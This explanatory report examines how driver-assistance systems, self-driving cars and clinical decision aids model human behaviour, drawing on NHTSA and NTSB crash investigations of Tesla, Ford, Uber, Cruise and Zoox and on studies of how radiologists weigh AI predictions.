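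NHTSA, however, based its finding of a defect on a repeated pattern of avoidable crashes and a comparison with other manufacturers' systems, in which Tesla was an outlier, rather than on a crash rate. Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for how much of the driving it did. Autopilot missed some obstacles because of technical limitations, and Tesla relied on drivers to make up for this. That safeguard failed because Tesla wrongly assumed that drivers would stay attentive.

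### Drivers who switched off the steering without knowing

Inattention was only part of the problem in the 111 crashes in which Autosteer had switched off. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running. In these crashes, the car then kept its speed and drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

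Autopilot's design assumed that drivers would know which parts of the system were on. Engineers call it "mode confusion" when they don't. Tesla's design made this more likely because Autopilot resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and then switched Autosteer off. In the other manufacturers' cars that NHTSA tested, lane centering paused while the driver steered and then resumed by itself. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from getting involved, even though the system needs their supervision.

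The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot", which it thought suggests that the driver is not in control. Other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team".

### The 2023 recall

In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla conceded in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The company promised more effective warnings and changes to reduce mode confusion.

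NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, attributes the crashes to a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse". Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions but that a designer could reasonably have expected. Tesla had always told drivers to pay attention, but an instruction is a poor prediction of behavior. A company that can foresee many people ignoring it has to design for those people too, so the crashes should not be blamed only on the drivers who disobeyed.

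On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. There was reason for doubt, because the design still relies on the driver to supervise the car, and the improved warnings are meant to get drivers to do so. Whether the warnings work depends largely on how the car determines that a driver needs one.

### Inferring attention from the steering wheel

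A car cannot observe attention, so a driver monitoring system must infer it from what sensors can measure. This makes the monitor a second model of human behavior, built to catch the failures of the first. For years, Autopilot's monitor measured torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. Inferring attention from torque relies on two assumptions that can be wrong: that a driver who moves the wheel slightly has their hands on it, and that a driver whose hands are on the wheel is paying attention.

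Researchers at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, tested how people respond to this kind of monitoring (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month.

When the car in this study didn't detect enough movement of the wheel, it first showed a small icon, a written message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, the car added warning tones. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

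The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Only 72 reminders went beyond the first stage. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver had 12 of those. Three of the four locked-out drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within minutes, two of them after two seconds, so they may not have understood what had happened.

The torque sensor sometimes missed hands that were on the wheel and sometimes mistook other contact for hands. In about half of the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. Drivers ended 126 reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body, and another 554 by turning a small dial on the steering wheel, which the car also accepted as a sign of engagement.

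Over the month, the drivers learned how the reminders worked. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated ones fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The videos suggest that the drivers did not become more attentive, although an engineer who looked only at the escalations would have concluded that they had. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time that drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the shares spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Once a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

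This is a feedback loop like the one in recommender systems. Drivers who have never seen a reminder move the wheel to steer, but after a few hundred reminders they may move it only to dismiss the message. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do just that.

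The reminders briefly drew drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77% of the time in the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder, but 56% of the time during it, because the message appeared on the car's central screen.

Mueller and colleagues were more positive about the later stages. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and even the driver who had 12 lockouts responded faster over time. The researchers concluded that escalating warnings change behavior. They also suggested, without having tested it, that warnings should begin earlier and adapt to drivers who keep disengaging.

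A study of 14 people, 12 of them men, cannot show how common these habits are among Tesla owners. The participants were also getting used to both the car and the system. The researchers analyzed behavior only around the reminders, so they could not say how attentive people were over whole trips. About a third of the first-stage reminders had no usable data on where the driver was looking. Tesla has since changed its monitoring, and the cars in the study had a cabin camera that Autopilot did not yet use to monitor drivers.

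### How habits change over a month

Unlike the Tesla study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared driving with partial automation to ordinary driving. Twenty-nine people each drove one of two 2017 Volvo S90s for four weeks, using its partial automation system, Pilot Assist, whenever they liked. The researchers recorded what share of highway time drivers spent using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing anything else that occupied their eyes and hands.

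Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analyzed three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both.

| Group | Without assistance, weeks 1–2 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Without assistance, weeks 3–4 | With Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
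| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second half of the month, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. A manufacturer that tested these drivers for only two weeks could have concluded that the system made people more careful. Group C was highly distracted with Pilot Assist from the beginning.

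The figures are uncertain. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes, so a single long distraction, such as a meal, could have changed the percentages noticeably. Several of the differences were not statistically significant, including group A's 18.8% versus 16.8%. According to IIHS's summary, all three groups were more distracted when they used Pilot Assist, but for groups A and B this was true only in the second half of the month.

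It is also unclear why group C behaved differently. The researchers had recruited its members for their high highway mileage and given them training that emphasized the system's benefits, so the software may not be responsible. Volvo told the researchers that it had meant the updates to improve the experience of using Pilot Assist, and that one change let drivers steer more before lane centering cut out, to keep them involved. The NTSB cites research that supports that aim, in which sharing the steering with the driver made a car follow its lane less precisely but improved the driver's engagement.

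### Gaze monitoring and two fatal BlueCruise crashes

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes comes much closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor does. But the system still needs a rule for inferring attention from gaze, and the NTSB found serious weaknesses in Ford's rule when it investigated two crashes involving Mustang Mach-Es. Both cars were in hands-free mode and hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before the crashes.

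The earlier crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. A Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Ford's system treated a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. Any glance at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds, restarted the count.

In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver spent four seconds looking at the central screen, following directions to a charging station. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Yet the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in that time.

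Ford's rule applied to each glance separately, so it did not account for repeated glances away from the road. For example, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and then glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without triggering an alert.

The car had alerted the San Antonio driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, after longer looks away. The NTSB calculated from these alerts and his final glances that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, expects monitors in top-rated cars to respond when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and the count restarts only after a two-second look at the road. Such a rule might have detected his inattention, but the data do not cover the whole 30 seconds, and he may have looked at the road long enough to restart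 the count.

A week later, at 3:16 a.m. in a highway work zone in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The system recorded that the Mach-E's driver had been looking toward the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from the cabin camera showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked a test driver to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windshield. The camera sat on the steering column facing the driver, so it could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the glass. Ford's monitor could detect which way a driver was looking but not what was blocking the view.

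### Alcohol, speed and the limits of blaming the monitor

A better monitor might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB's probable cause included the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, as well as distraction and overreliance on the automation. She was also driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. At 45 mph, the car's collision systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the force of the impact.

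Alcohol may also have played a part in the San Antonio crash, but there the impaired driver was the one in the stopped Honda, which could explain why he had stopped in the middle lane. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver didn't respond because of distraction caused by overreliance on BlueCruise.

Some drivers will be drunk, tired or in a hurry, and a realistic model of human behavior has to include them. Ford had designed the gaze monitor to detect only distraction. A separate feature in its cars detected drowsiness by measuring variations in the driver's steering, so it could not work while the car was steering itself.

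Ford's design also made speeding easier. The cars had a feature that could adjust the cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB listed the poor integration of this feature with BlueCruise as another contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash. Ford relied on drivers to judge what speed was safe given the weaknesses of the car's sensors, an approach the NTSB called "not an effective safety strategy".

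The investigators also credited Ford with restricting hands-free mode to suitable highways, so the company does not depend on drivers to obey a rule about where to use it. Tesla, in contrast, relied on drivers to follow its advice about road conditions, and 145 of the crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot review happened on slippery roads where Tesla recommended against using the system. The NTSB also considered Ford's monitoring of both gaze and torque an improvement on monitoring torque alone.

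Ford defended how the cruise control responds to stopped vehicles, saying that its approach to false alarms was in line with the rest of the industry. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it, and keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. The board also called for federal standards, noting in its statement on the crashes that the United States has no performance standards for these systems (NTSB, 2026).

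### Full Self-Driving and videos of sleeping drivers

By late 2026, NHTSA had shifted its attention to FSD. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two investigations. One, which the agency opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and more than 50 reports of traffic violations, and mainly concerns what the software does. The other, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether FSD fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. This one involves an assumption about human behavior, because a driver who gets no warning has to notice unaided that visibility has become too poor for the system.

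In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on an NBC News report. NBC News had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats.

If the drivers really were asleep, the videos show that the safeguards can fail, but they give little indication of how often this happens. People post and share videos because they are striking, and nobody has counted the trips on which a driver nodded off and the car responded properly. Tesla did not immediately comment on the letter. The company says Autopilot and FSD both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

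### Why each crash needs its own explanation

A crash with driver assistance switched on is not always evidence of inattentive supervision. One example is a crash in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026, in which a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on (Fortune, 2026).

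Within days, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account, saying that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down and had kept pressing it even after the crash (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirmed that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The driver was apparently right that he had turned FSD on, but it was not controlling the car's speed when the car hit the house.

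Closer monitoring of the driver's gaze might help when an inattentive driver fails to react to a hazard, but there is no evidence so far that it would have helped in Katy, where the driver floored the accelerator. Investigators have not yet explained why he did. According to the police report, he was not drunk. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1.

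Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was in use, with about two dozen reported deaths, according to Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. That suspicion is weak evidence of what caused a crash, as the 489 crashes that dropped out of the Autopilot investigation show.

The public often lacks the information needed to analyze these crashes further. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data listed driver assistance as engaged, but the details were redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that details were also redacted in federal records of three other crashes. These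 cases may resemble the frontal crashes in the Autopilot investigation, the Katy crash, or neither.

Manufacturers can also lack information about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash. The board wants regulators to require cars with partial automation to record what the system and the driver are doing, and to notify the manufacturer automatically of serious crashes.

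Even with good data, people may disagree about who is responsible for a crash. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing a young woman standing nearby. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control. Tesla blamed him. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design and marketing had encouraged him to trust the car too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

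## Self-driving cars that predict what other road users will do

Braking and steering take time, so a self-driving car that reacted only to where people are now would often react too late. Developers therefore build in a model of what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians are likely to do next.

### From detection to a planned path

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 predicted the movements of other road users. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects around the car. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then assigned it a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be assigned the goal of continuing along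 that lane. The software used the goal and the record of where the object had been to forecast several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's own path, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

The software's assumptions about human behavior are mainly assumptions about road users' goals. The planner leaves room only for movements that the software has forecast. If the designers leave out something that people do, the car can detect a person clearly and still not slow down until that person is in the way.

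### The Tempe crash

The woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a person's movement to forecast that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

Another design choice made the problem worse, because the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what followed.

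| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
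| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changing labels were a perception error. But the sensors detected something 5.6 seconds before the crash, which was enough time to stop, and kept detecting it as it crossed the road. The software made a prediction error when it discarded that evidence of movement with each new label and fell back on assumptions about what vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects do. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

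The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. When that second ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown before hitting the woman at 39 mph.

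Uber relied on the safety operator to step in, but she had been looking down toward her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking for times when Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

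The woman was crossing illegally, and the NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgment. Illegal crossings and impaired pedestrians are both common enough that designers should account for them. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the company had not corrected the assumption.

### Wrong guesses about other drivers

In February 2016, a Google self-driving Lexus was preparing to turn right in Mountain View, California, when it detected sandbags around a storm drain. It had to move left within its wide lane to get past them, and a bus was approaching from behind. The Lexus was going 2 mph and the bus 15 mph when they collided, according to DW.

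IndustryWeek's *Google Racks Up Its First Self-Driving Accident* reports that the car detected the bus, but its software predicted that the bus would yield. The test driver had also seen the bus, in the mirror, but expected it to yield and did not take over. Even an attentive supervisor is a weak check on prediction errors like this one if they share the software's assumptions about people. In a monthly report quoted by The Robot Report, Google accepted some responsibility and guessed that the bus driver had expected the car to stay put. It added that human drivers misunderstand each other in this way every day.

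In June 2022, a car operated by Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, was turning left across the path of an oncoming car. The other car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) explains that the software expected the other driver to turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on collision. The driver went straight on and hit the back right side of the Cruise car.

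The self-driving car had no safety driver, and its software had correctly detected the other car's speed and lane. But the software wrongly treated the lane as a reliable sign of what the other driver would do. That driver was already speeding, which was some reason to doubt that they would obey the lane markings.

Cruise argued that the software had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to cause a serious collision. The police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) notes that the company filed the recall at NHTSA's suggestion. The crash was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type. But very few of those turns can have involved someone speeding toward the car in a turning lane, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the software handled such drivers. Cruise concluded that its updated software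 would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

A forecast can be wrong for reasons other than a wrong model of people. In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had seen both sections of the bus before the rear one hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it then assumed that the front section was still moving forward and pulling the rear along, even though the bus was slowing down. This is at most a marginal case of a human-model failure, because the main error was about how a partly hidden, jointed vehicle moves and had little to do with the driver's intentions.

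### The freezing robot problem

One response to crashes like these is to have the car allow for more possible human actions. Allowing for too many can leave a robot unable to move. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

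Forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go. If a program predicts each person's path separately, the areas where people might be will quickly grow to cover all the space in front of the robot. Some researchers therefore tried to make the individual forecasts more precise.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that a robot could freeze even if it knew each person's path exactly. If several people are walking toward it shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed will find no gap and will try to go around the whole group. But the people would probably move apart to let the robot through, as they do for each other. Their paths depend partly on what the robot does, and a planner that ignores this misses usable routes.

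Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At densities of nearly one person per square meter, a planner that modeled people and the robot as avoiding each other did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run without the cooperation model, the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

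Excessive caution can be dangerous on roads too. In April 2024, motorcyclists rear-ended two test cars belonging to Zoox, a robotaxi company. Zoox acknowledged that both cars had braked unnecessarily hard, one for a cyclist alongside it and the other for a collision the software wrongly anticipated. NHTSA found that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox initially argued that the problem was too minor and rare to count as a defect, but it filed a recall in March 2025.

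Expecting cooperation is also risky, as when Google's software expected the bus to cooperate. The assumption is safer to test in a dining hall, where everyone moves at walking pace and a person who doesn't make room can usually still step aside at the last moment. A car in traffic has to expect some cooperation, or it would never merge, but it also has to detect quickly when someone is not going to cooperate.

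### Lowering confidence when people act unexpectedly

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a way for a robot to detect when its forecasts are failing. Their robot assumes that a person is walking to a known destination and follows Boltzmann rationality. In that model, β measures how reliably people choose the better option, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how far the robot should trust its model. If someone swerves around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, the person is behaving sensibly and the robot's model is incomplete.

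The robot considers several values of β and keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each. After every movement it observes, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(\text{movement} \mid \beta)\; b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(\text{movement} \mid \beta')\; b(\beta')}$$

The Boltzmann formula gives $P(\text{movement} \mid \beta)$, the probability of that movement for a given β. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the β values that made the movement likely and lowers the probability of the others.

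In a constructed example, a pedestrian is walking along the sidewalk, and the car's model assumes she is heading for a bus stop further along. At each step she can continue or turn toward the road, and the model assigns continuing a value 1 higher than turning. The car considers only two values of β. It initially assigns 80% probability to β = 4, which means the model describes her well, and 20% to β = 0, which means the model is useless. She then takes a step toward the road.

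| | β = 4 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a step toward the road | 1.8% | 50% |
| Product of the two | 0.014 | 0.100 |
| Probability after the step | 13% | 87% |

Before the step, the car estimated an 11% chance that she would turn toward the road. It now estimates a 44% chance that her next step will also be toward the road, which is a reason to slow down or leave more space. A car with β fixed at 4 would still estimate 1.8%. If she returns to walking straight ahead, the car's confidence recovers more slowly than it fell, taking about five ordinary steps to undo the effect of the one unexpected step.

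Fisac and colleagues tested their method, which adapts β, on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter flying nearby. They compared it with two versions that kept β fixed, one at a very high value and the other at a very low value. When people walked straight to a destination in the robot's model, all three versions performed similarly. When people had to avoid a coffee spill, the adaptive version kept a greater distance from them and finished sooner. When people headed for a destination missing from the robot's model, the adaptive version was no safer than the others but several seconds faster.

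These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy setting with one pedestrian and a slow, light aircraft. In a car, a lower β indicates that the model is failing, but not where the person is going. The method also needs an unbroken record of someone's movements, which Uber's software did not keep in Tempe. It assumes that people do not react to the robot, so it does not solve the freezing problem. In a dense crowd, it could make freezing more likely by widening the forecasts for everyone who does something unexpected.

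### Learning predictions from recorded driving

The robot in these tests started with a list of places where the person might be going. Fisac and colleagues also describe the common alternative, supervised learning, in which a program learns from recordings to predict people's next actions from their recent ones. Driving data suits this approach because each recording already contains the right answer, which is what the road user did next. The network in *Uncertainty-Aware Driver Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2019), for example, uses data from several sensors to predict a range of paths that a driver might take and to estimate how uncertain those predictions are at different times into the future.

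Developers of self-driving cars now rely heavily on prediction models trained on recordings of traffic, so engineers don't have to list behaviors such as jaywalking by hand. But the model of human behavior then depends on what the recordings contain, and behavior that is rare in them may get too little weight. The program's confidence estimates come from the same recordings, so they can be wrong in the same situations.

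Overconfident predictions remain a problem, as shown by an empty Zoox robotaxi's collision with a passenger car in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how the software could fail when a car edged out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly. By the time the other car had stopped, it could be too late to avoid a collision.

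Drivers often creep forward to get a better view, so a car that creeps forward may then either pull out or wait. A cautious forecast would have allowed for both. This is harder at high speed, because the robotaxi has to commit to a path before the other driver's intention is clear.

Zoox suspended its driverless service, then resumed it first in areas where its vehicles stayed below 40 mph. By April 17 it had updated the software on all its vehicles on public roads, and the recall covered 270 of them. The filing does not explain why the software was so confident, so it is hard to tell whether the update corrected its overconfidence in general or only its forecasts for cars creeping out of driveways.

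## Decision aids that assume experts will use them well

Unlike self-driving cars, which act on their own predictions, most AI tools in medicine pass theirs to a professional, who makes the decision. For instance, a program might estimate a 70% chance that an X-ray shows pneumonia and leave the diagnosis to a radiologist. The designers of such decision aids assume that a trained person will correctly combine accurate advice, or a clear alarm, with what they already know. They therefore expect the person and the machine to do better together than either would alone.

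There are good reasons to expect this. Experts often know things that the machine does not, such as a patient's medical history. And on average, extra information can't hurt someone who weighs evidence perfectly, because they give it only as much weight as it deserves. If experts weighed evidence this way, a hospital could judge a decision aid by the accuracy of its predictions and ignore how people use them.

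### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by asking 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Across four conditions, the researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and did not use clinical histories. The researchers used the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, because most of the abnormalities have no definitive test.

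Most participants saw each patient only once, but 68 assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the advice changed each radiologist's assessment of a given patient. About half of the 68 waited at least two weeks before seeing a patient again, to give them time to forget the case.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' judgment. They also took 4% longer. Clinical histories reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which suggests that they had useful information that the AI lacked.

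The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

### Two mistakes in weighing the advice

Agarwal and colleagues used the repeat assessments to estimate how radiologists weighed the AI's predictions against their own judgment. Their model uses odds, meaning the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form it is

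$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Under Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine the evidence, $b$ and $d$ both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio takes into account what the radiologist already knows. The researchers call it automation neglect when $b$ is smaller than $d$, meaning the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, and automation bias when $b$ is larger than $d$.

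The estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI's prediction ($b$) and 0.88 on the radiologist's own assessment ($d$), which is strong automation neglect. In a hypothetical example, a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI then makes a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to 69%, but with the estimated weights it rises only to 34%.

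With automation neglect alone, people underuse good advice but still adjust their judgments in the right direction. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgment, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This mistake could move their judgments in the wrong direction.

Suppose, in another constructed example, that 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch and puts the chance at 50%, and the AI reports 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, it looks like further evidence of an abnormality, and the estimated weights would raise the radiologist's probability to 59%. But the AI has analyzed the same cloudy patch. If it normally reports a much higher figure when such a patch is a real abnormality, 30% is a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should go below 50%.

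The table shows how the AI's predictions affected the radiologists' error, depending on how the advice would look to someone who ignored this overlap. Error runs from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.22 in the experiment.

| How the advice looks if the overlap is ignored | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than it is | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Stronger than it is | 52.4% | +0.032 |
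| Like evidence for the opposite conclusion | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first row almost exactly offset the losses in the other two.

Lack of effort or instruction probably doesn't explain the mistakes. The researchers showed participants 50 examples of the AI's output and told them that it used only the X-ray. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Longer experience with the tool might help, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Radiologists also varied a good deal, and 48% of them improved with the AI. The specialists' consensus could be wrong in some cases, though the results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer.

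*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studied how people update their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the doctors clearly gained much less from the model than they could have.

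If radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgment badly, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases of one common abnormality, balancing diagnostic errors against the cost of radiologists' time. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, the best plan would often be to have them read cases with the AI's help. But for radiologists who behave as the participants did, the best plan gave about half of the cases to the AI alone and most of the rest to radiologists who couldn't see its prediction, even when missed diagnoses were weighted very heavily. Hospitals would face legal and regulatory obstacles to leaving cases to the AI alone.

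### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Staff can trust a decision aid too much or too little. Automation bias usually means accepting a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. With alert fatigue, people who get too many alarms, most of them false, stop responding even to the real ones.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, shows how strong automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real products make far fewer errors, and nobody's health depended on these ratings, so the effect in clinics could be quite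 different.

This can be consistent with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight, because the same person could underuse good advice and still follow bad advice. Agarwal and colleagues estimated an average over many predictions, most of them informative, whereas Dratsch and colleagues measured what happened when the advice was wrong.

The absence of an alarm can mislead people too. In another small study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI.

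The Epic Sepsis Model shows how an alarm can create a risk of alert fatigue. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Sánchez, an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. At those rates, in every 1,000 stays it would flag about 22 patients with sepsis, miss about 44, and flag about 160 who did not have it.

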